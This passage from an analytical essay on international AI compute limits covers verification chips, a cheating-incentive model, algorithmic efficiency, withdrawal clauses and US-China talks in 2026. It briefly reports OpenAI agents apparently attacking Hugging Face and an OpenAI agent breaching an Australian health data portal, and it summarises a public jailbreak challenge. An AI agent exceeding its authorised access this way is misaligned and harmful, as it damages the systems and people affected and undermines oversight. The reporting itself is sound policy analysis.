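Taiwan is a further complication because China claims it and most governments do not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement under which Taiwan accepts IAEA inspections without being a party to the NPT.

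The two proposals also conflict. Belfield thinks withholding chips would work because new chips quickly make old ones uncompetitive, so stockpiling does little good. The MIRI draft would ban research into better chips, so a country's old stock would stay useful for longer.

### Chips that enforce the rules

Inspectors would have less to do if AI chips could show how their owners had used them. Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" in *Part III*, the last of three reports on the idea. Each chip would share a sealed case with a small security processor. The processor could record what the chip did and send other countries a signed report that the chip's owner could not fake. It could also block work that broke the agreed rules. If someone opened the case, the device would disable itself.

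Each country would worry that a rival had hidden a back door in the design. Experts have long suspected the US National Security Agency of weakening an encryption standard in this way. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rivals could design the device together, or that each side could supply its own security processor for a device that works only if both processors agree. Inspectors would also examine a random sample of chips from the factory. If they checked one chip in every 1,000 and close examination always revealed tampering, they would have a 63 per cent chance of detecting it when 1,000 chips had been altered (1 − 0.999^1000), and a chance of over 99 per cent when 5,000 had been.

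This technology isn't ready. Scher and colleagues, drawing on an earlier study, expect it to take two to five years to develop a version that could resist a capable government. They had seen little progress in the year since that study. Until then, human inspectors would have to do most of the checking. Older chips without the device would also need monitoring for years afterwards.

### How slow detection makes cheating pay

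Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to ask when a country would break an agreement in secret. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side. Losing the race is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe, which would hurt both sides. The value of cheating is then:

value of winning × (1 − risk of catastrophe) × chance of winning

The suggested values are 1.5 for winning and 10 per cent for the risk of catastrophe. Cheating is then worth 1.35 times the chance of winning, so it is better than complying, which is worth 1, only if that chance is above 74 per cent. A cheater caught at once has little advantage, because its rival starts racing too.

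To see the effect of slow detection, suppose that the cheat's chance of winning starts at 50 per cent and rises by 5 percentage points for each month it goes undetected:

| Months before detection | Chance of winning | Value of cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.68 |
| 3 | 65% | 0.88 |
| 6 | 80% | 1.08 |

With these numbers, cheating is worthwhile if detection takes more than about 4.8 months. Inspectors wouldn't need to catch every violation immediately, but a system that took half a year to notice one would fail to deter cheating. Nobody knows how much advantage a month's head start gives. If it added 10 points, inspectors would have only 2.4 months to detect a violation.

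The model makes cheating look less attractive than it probably is, since most governments would rather lose to a rival than suffer a catastrophe. If losing were worth 0.3, cheating would pay above a 68 per cent chance of winning, or after about 3.5 months. A greater danger works the other way. At a risk above one-third, cheating would not pay even for a country certain to win, because 1.5 × 2/3 = 1. (Aarne and Petrie print this cutoff as one divided by the value of winning, which would be two-thirds, but their own formula gives one-third.)

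The same calculation applies to joining an agreement. A leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning an open race would have an expected payoff of 1.08 from racing, so others would have to offer concessions that made the agreement worth at least that much to the leader.

If chips only report violations, both sides keep large amounts of unrestricted computing power, and a collapse of the agreement could set off a very fast race. Chips that block forbidden work would make cheating harder, but a country that found a way around the block could get far ahead while its rival's chips were still restricted. Aarne and Petrie think this second danger might make some governments unwilling to sign.

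### How better methods erode a fixed cap

The main technical objection to a compute cap is that researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. If this efficiency triples every year, then after three years a run at the cap achieves what would have taken 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times as much compute when the cap began. Researchers call this adjusted amount effective compute. To keep the effective limit where it started, governments would have to lower the cap by the same factor:

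| Efficiency gain per year | Effective compute after three years at a fixed cap | Where a cap of 10^24 FLOP would have to be by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8 times | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| 3 times | 27 times | 3.7 × 10^22 |
| 6 times | 216 times | 4.6 × 10^21 |
| 10 times | 1,000 times | 1.0 × 10^21 |

If training efficiency improved sixfold each year, a permitted run of 10^24 FLOP could after three years achieve what would have taken about 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP at the start. That is more than twice the 10^26 FLOP that the largest runs have probably passed.

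Estimates of the real rate vary widely. Bengio and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found gains of 2 to 6 times a year. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain AI, gives a range of 3 to 60 times from several studies. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares pairs of models directly and finds gains of 2 to 400 times, with a median of about 10, but describes this method as quite unreliable. The high figures may reflect a few unusual pairs of models. Even at the low estimates, a fixed cap would become much looser within a few years.

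Average rates of algorithmic progress can also hide sudden jumps. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gains to two changes, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A cap might therefore work well for several years and then become too loose within months.

Supporters reply that governments can adjust a cap. In the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could lower a threshold immediately if waiting would be dangerous, much faster than the Montreal Protocol's adjustments. But the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it, so either the United States or China could block a lasting reduction. Belfield's threshold would instead rise over time so that it covered only a few of the largest models. That would keep the rules manageable, but models below the threshold would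 become steadily more capable.

Lowering the cap works only while inspectors can find the computers that could exceed it. According to the MIRI draft's figures, 16 chips need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. If efficiency tripled each year, the same chips could achieve an equivalent result in 27 days three years later. *The Closing Window* concludes that compute limits would eventually become unworkable if progress continued, for example if a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Because a compute cap alone can only delay AI development, Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well, even though this would limit scientific freedom.

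A cap on training compute may remain effective for longer than average rates of algorithmic progress suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports that an earlier study found a 22,000-fold efficiency gain over a decade, but that the gain could be as low as 20-fold for very small training runs of 10^16 FLOP. At that lower rate, about 1.35 times a year, algorithmic progress would loosen a cap by a factor of only 2.5 in three years. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which new methods help only developers with ever more compute, so capabilities would stagnate if compute stopped growing. But 10^16 FLOP is a hundred million times less than the MIRI ceiling, so the low rate may not apply to runs near that ceiling. A cap would also give researchers a strong reason to look for methods that suit smaller runs.

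Monitoring compute also can't show what a model can do or what its users intend, because it only measures how much arithmetic a computer does. It reveals little about new ideas, improvements that need little computing, or new uses for existing models, which have become more important. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models were not capable enough to contribute much to building superintelligence, so inspectors could concentrate on training. But if Amodei is right that AI is now helping to build its own successors, an agreement would also have to control how companies use their existing models for research, which is much harder to check.

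### How a limit would end

Governments are unlikely to give up a valuable technology without knowing when they could get it back. Finke studies "relaxation conditions", the tests that must be met before a compute limit could rise. A good condition should track the danger, respect countries' independence and leave little room for argument about whether they have met it. Ideally, it would also have worked in an earlier treaty.

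Every condition for lifting the limit has drawbacks. A fixed end date is easy to verify, but the danger might not have passed by then, and companies could spend the final months preparing to race. A period without AI accidents would be weak evidence that more powerful systems were safe, and someone who wanted to keep the limit could deliberately cause an accident. An expert panel could judge safety directly, but governments might not accept its verdict.

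Technical tests would be more precise. For example, a model above a certain level of ability might have to withstand attempts to make it produce harmful material. Finke describes one system that nobody defeated on all ten test cases in 3,000 hours of testing. When its developers opened the challenge to the public, several people defeated it on all ten within five days. A government could have used the first result to meet a badly written condition.

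Finke therefore recommends starting with a five-year limit and using that time to write the conditions. A new organisation would propose them, and they would have to cover loss of control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the parties could not agree after five years, they could extend the limit by two years or end it. Like the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, this plan puts off the hardest decisions until governments know more, but unlike the convention, it starts with restrictions. However, a fixed cap could become much less restrictive over five years. If efficiency tripled every year, a permitted training run at the end would achieve as much as one using 243 times the computing power at the start.

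A country could also withdraw early, with four months' notice, if extraordinary events threatened its interests. Finke has in mind a country outside the agreement that suddenly acquires enough chips to catch up. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so members would have time to leave and stay ahead. If no outsider could realistically build frontier AI, he would leave out the right to withdraw.

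Four months' notice would give the other members less protection, because the departing country would already have data centres. Once the notice ran out, 100,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month. The danger would also grow during the agreement if countries kept adding chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models agreements to restrain AI, assumes that total computing capacity doubles every six months and that four times as much research compute doubles the pace of progress. On those assumptions, a country that left after two years would have 16 times as much compute as at the start and could advance four times as fast.

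The MIRI draft allows limits on chip production and requires twelve months' notice of withdrawal. A departing country would also have to give up its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or make them unusable. This would greatly reduce the risk of breakout, but a government that believed its vital interests were at stake would have little reason to obey. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem and cite North Korea, which built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

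The two plans also differ on what happens if the parties can't agree that AI has become safe. The MIRI limit would stay in force indefinitely, so a country that wanted to resume development would have to persuade the others or withdraw. Finke's limit would expire after five years unless the parties made a new agreement, and a country that wanted to race could refuse to extend it. The expiry date would probably make his plan easier for governments to sign, but it also means the limit might not last.

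## Are the United States and China willing to accept limits?

A limit on frontier AI would achieve little without both the United States and China. By early December 2026 the two governments had agreed to discuss the technology and to warn each other about serious accidents. They had not agreed to build less powerful systems or to build them more slowly.

Governments can agree to share information about a dangerous technology, adopt rules of conduct for using it, or limit what they develop. A cap on training compute would limit development. A promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons is a rule of conduct, and the United States and China could both honor it while training models a thousand times larger than today's.

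| Date | What the two governments did | Kind of agreement | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Held talks in Geneva | Sharing information | No agreement |
| November 2024 | Affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Rule of conduct | Statement by the two presidents |
| May 2026 | Agreed to begin a dialogue on AI | Sharing information | Announcement |
| September 2026 | Agreed on a channel for AI incidents and further talks | Sharing information | Announcement |
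| November 2026 | Agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI | Rule of conduct | An American official's account |
| November 2026 | Agreed on "joint guardrails", according to Trump | Unknown | Remark to reporters |

### From Geneva to Washington

The US and Chinese governments held their first talks on AI on 14 May 2024, when about nine officials from each country met for seven hours in Geneva. Bloomberg's *Seven Hours in Geneva Hotel Highlight US-China Struggle on AI* (2024) reports that the head of the US AI Safety Institute gave a long presentation on testing and monitoring. Her Chinese counterpart was a diplomat responsible for relations with North America. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment concluded that China saw the talks as part of managing its relationship with the United States, while the Americans saw them as part of managing AI.

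Biden administration officials described the talks as cordial, though the meeting produced no agreement and no date for another. Four attendees later gave the Los Angeles Times a gloomier account, recalling that the Chinese team dismissed the danger of runaway AI as academic and soon turned to American export controls.

That November, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Peru and affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times describes this as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which would be a much broader promise. The leaders' statement still allows a country to use AI to detect incoming missiles or recommend targets. Little more cooperation followed, according to The Star's *Beijing says China, US should work together to promote AI governance* (2026). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, urged the incoming Trump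 team to continue the talks but found it uninterested.

The Trump administration changed its mind in the spring of 2026, after the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to break into computer systems alarmed officials in both countries. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to begin a dialogue. In September their negotiators discussed AI during trade consultations (Xinhua, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). A summit in Washington a few days later produced the incident channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

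### What the November meeting produced

On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced AI models before release. He said a channel between the two governments would let each alert the other to serious incidents. But he warned against "illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

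On 19 November, before meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*). Xi then told Trump that their countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure it always remains under human control. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* says both sides pledged to cooperate more on AI, but Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) attributes the proposal only to Xi. Xinhua also doesn't mention the incident channel, whose details the leaders were due to settle that day.

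Back in Washington the next day, Trump announced that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". This doesn't necessarily contradict his speech, since a deal between two presidents isn't global regulation. But he gave no details, and at the same briefing he promised to keep pushing for new data centres in the United States. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), which reports these remarks, concludes that the trip mostly produced agreements to continue talking.

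Bessent was more specific about military AI, telling CNBC that both presidents wanted a human involved in any major military operation, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this understanding. Much would depend on the missing definitions. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a target chosen by software is "involved" in the decision, and no inspector could tell afterwards how carefully the officer had considered it.

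Each government has reason to keep such a promise, because neither wants to lose control of its own forces. But they would be tempted to break it in a war if machines could decide faster than people. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army already wants AI to help it act faster than its opponents, and he fears that commanders under pressure will come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

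The incident channel also needs rules before it can work. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree which incidents to share. Triolo thinks an AI agent's unauthorised access to computers in either country might qualify, while Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

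The attack on Hugging Face shows why domestic reporting matters. It took place on 11–13 July, but according to OpenAI's technical report, the company didn't conclude until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. The US government could hardly have warned China about the agents before OpenAI knew what they had done.

Trump and Xi will probably meet again at the G20 summit of major economies. The summit is on 14 and 15 December, according to WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026). The United States has narrowed the agenda to its own economic priorities and has not invited the heads of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, according to Cotidianul's *SUA nu îi invită pe șefii FMI și Băncii Mondiale* (2026). Trump and Xi also need to decide what happens when their trade truce expires on 10 January. They could still announce details of their guardrails, but they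 will have to divide their attention between AI and tariffs.

### Why neither side offers a limit

American officials mostly defend their position by pointing to the race with China. Trump says regulation would hold the country back, and Bessent calls the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Some former officials also distrust Chinese promises. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks, wants the administration to approach AI diplomacy with realistic expectations. The Los Angeles Times reports that many in Washington regret earlier deals with China on trade and cybersecurity, which they think put American companies at a disadvantage.

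Chinese officials suspect that the United States wants to make its lead permanent. Sullivan said they "naturally" see any American proposal to restrict a capability as "a trap". The export controls encourage this suspicion, because Washington proposes joint safety measures while trying to deny China the best chips. Asia Times (2026) reported that some Chinese commentators argued Washington had sought the September talks because it feared China was winning.

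China supports AI governance but not a slowdown in AI development. Xi has called for laws, monitoring and emergency response systems, all of which could coexist with rapid development. In May, China's foreign ministry spoke of promoting AI's development and improving its governance together (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)).

Whether a limit would really preserve the American lead depends on its form. Suppose Chinese developers are 6.5 months behind and both countries would otherwise advance at the same speed:

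| Form of limit | What happens to the American lead |
|---|---|
| Both countries freeze at their present level | China stays behind for as long as the freeze lasts |
| Both advance at half speed | China takes 13 months, instead of 6.5, to reach today's American level |
| Neither may go beyond today's American level | China catches up in 6.5 months |

China has reason to object to the first two, and the United States to the third, a common ceiling. The MIRI draft is close to a freeze. Even if China accepted a freeze, it might come to resent its position, as Japan did under the Washington Naval Treaty. A common ceiling would be easier for China to accept, but an American president would have to tell voters that the country was giving up its lead.

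How much China wants to reach AGI is also unclear. Sullivan thinks its leaders care more about using AI in factories and other industries, and that they therefore found American warnings about extreme risks rather abstract. If he is right, China would give up relatively little by accepting a limit on the frontier, but its leaders might also think that Americans created the danger and should stop it by themselves. Remler doubts that China chose to be behind. He points to Chinese researchers who complain that they lack computing power and may never catch up. If Remler is right, China has more to lose from a freeze, though it might accept a ceiling it could reach.

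Access to more chips might persuade China to accept limits, but Bessent reports that China has ordered few of the H200 chips it can buy under licence, as it tries to build its own. China might still buy the most advanced chips, but Trump has ruled out selling them.

Any bargain would also have to outlast the leaders who made it. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*), but Trump has about two years left in office. A formal treaty could bind his successor, but two-thirds of the US Senate would have to approve it. American opinion may be moving toward limits. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Her party will control Congress from January, though most of its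 members have not gone that far.

### The hotline and the rules at sea

The United States and the Soviet Union also agreed on ways to avoid accidents before they limited their weapons. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow sometimes took many hours to arrive. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teletype link, the "hotline", so their leaders could exchange written messages quickly. They used it during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967 to explain naval movements that might otherwise have looked like preparations to intervene.

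The hotline did not restrict any weapons, and the American stockpile kept growing until 1967. A treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water followed six weeks after the hotline agreement, but negotiators had been working on a test ban since 1958, so the hotline can't have been its main cause. The Cuban missile crisis probably encouraged both. The test ban also did little to limit weapons development, because both countries kept testing underground. The first limits on long-range missiles came in 1972, nine years after the hotline.

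American and Soviet warships had been following one another closely, sometimes colliding or aiming their guns at each other. In the Incidents at Sea agreement of May 1972, the two countries promised that their ships would keep clear of one another, signal their movements and stop simulating attacks. Naval officers met every year to discuss violations. Dangerous encounters became less common, though neither side gave up any ships. In 1988, however, two Soviet warships deliberately bumped American ones in the Black Sea.

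The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement one day before SALT I and the ABM Treaty, so in that case rules of conduct neither replaced arms limits nor produced them. Limits became possible once the Soviet Union had nearly caught up in missiles and satellites could count the missiles on each side. AI negotiators don't yet have a comparable way to check what each side has, and China is still behind the United States in AI.

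The United States and China have a less encouraging record at sea. They signed a military maritime safety agreement in 1998, and China's navy has since become the world's largest by number of ships, with no treaty to restrain it. China suspended the agreement's regular meetings in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. The meetings resumed in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. An AI channel could fail in the same way when the two governments most needed it.

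Emergency channels are still worth having, because they cost little and could prevent a war that began with a misunderstanding. They might delay limits if leaders could point to them as proof that they had dealt with the problem, though there is little evidence that this happened during the Cold War. A more serious problem is that AI limits would not arrive until 2035 if they followed the September agreement as slowly as missile limits followed the hotline. The exchange of testing methods could do more to bring limits closer, because governments that measured dangerous abilities the same way would have less to argue about when setting a threshold.

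### What the United Nations and other countries can do

In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted an American resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI with more than 110 co-sponsors, including China. That July it adopted a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries share in the technology. Neither resolution is binding. In 2025 the Assembly created a panel of 40 scientists to assess AI and an annual meeting for governments to discuss how to govern it, but neither can restrict what anyone builds. The Security Council can impose obligations on all UN members, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions.

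China has also proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, which could be based in Shanghai. The United States rejects regulation through international bodies, according to Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. The plan may win China influence among countries that want access to AI, but an organisation without the United States could not limit the companies that now lead in AI.

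Other countries have good reason not to leave AI governance to the United States and China. Australia reported that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, and the new incident channel gives Australia no right to a warning. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said in Shenzhen that it was "past time" for international rules.

Governments can set conditions for companies that sell AI in their countries. The European Union already requires developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP to assess serious risks and report serious incidents, wherever the developers are based. Other countries could adopt similar rules and share the reports, which would give them information that the United States and China might prefer to keep to themselves. But a company could avoid the rules by using its most dangerous model only internally or by not selling it in those countries.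 The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea have more direct power, because developers need their chip-making machines, processors and memory. But all three depend on the United States for their security, so they are unlikely to use that power against its wishes.

Other countries can also develop ways to check compliance with a limit before the United States and China are ready to accept one. In 1976, at Sweden's suggestion, an international group of scientists began working out how countries could pool seismic measurements to detect underground nuclear tests, even though governments had not agreed to ban them. When governments negotiated a complete test ban in the 1990s, they based its monitoring network largely on the group's work. The United States and China have signed that treaty but never ratified it, so it is not in force. The network has nevertheless detected all six of North Korea's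 declared nuclear tests.
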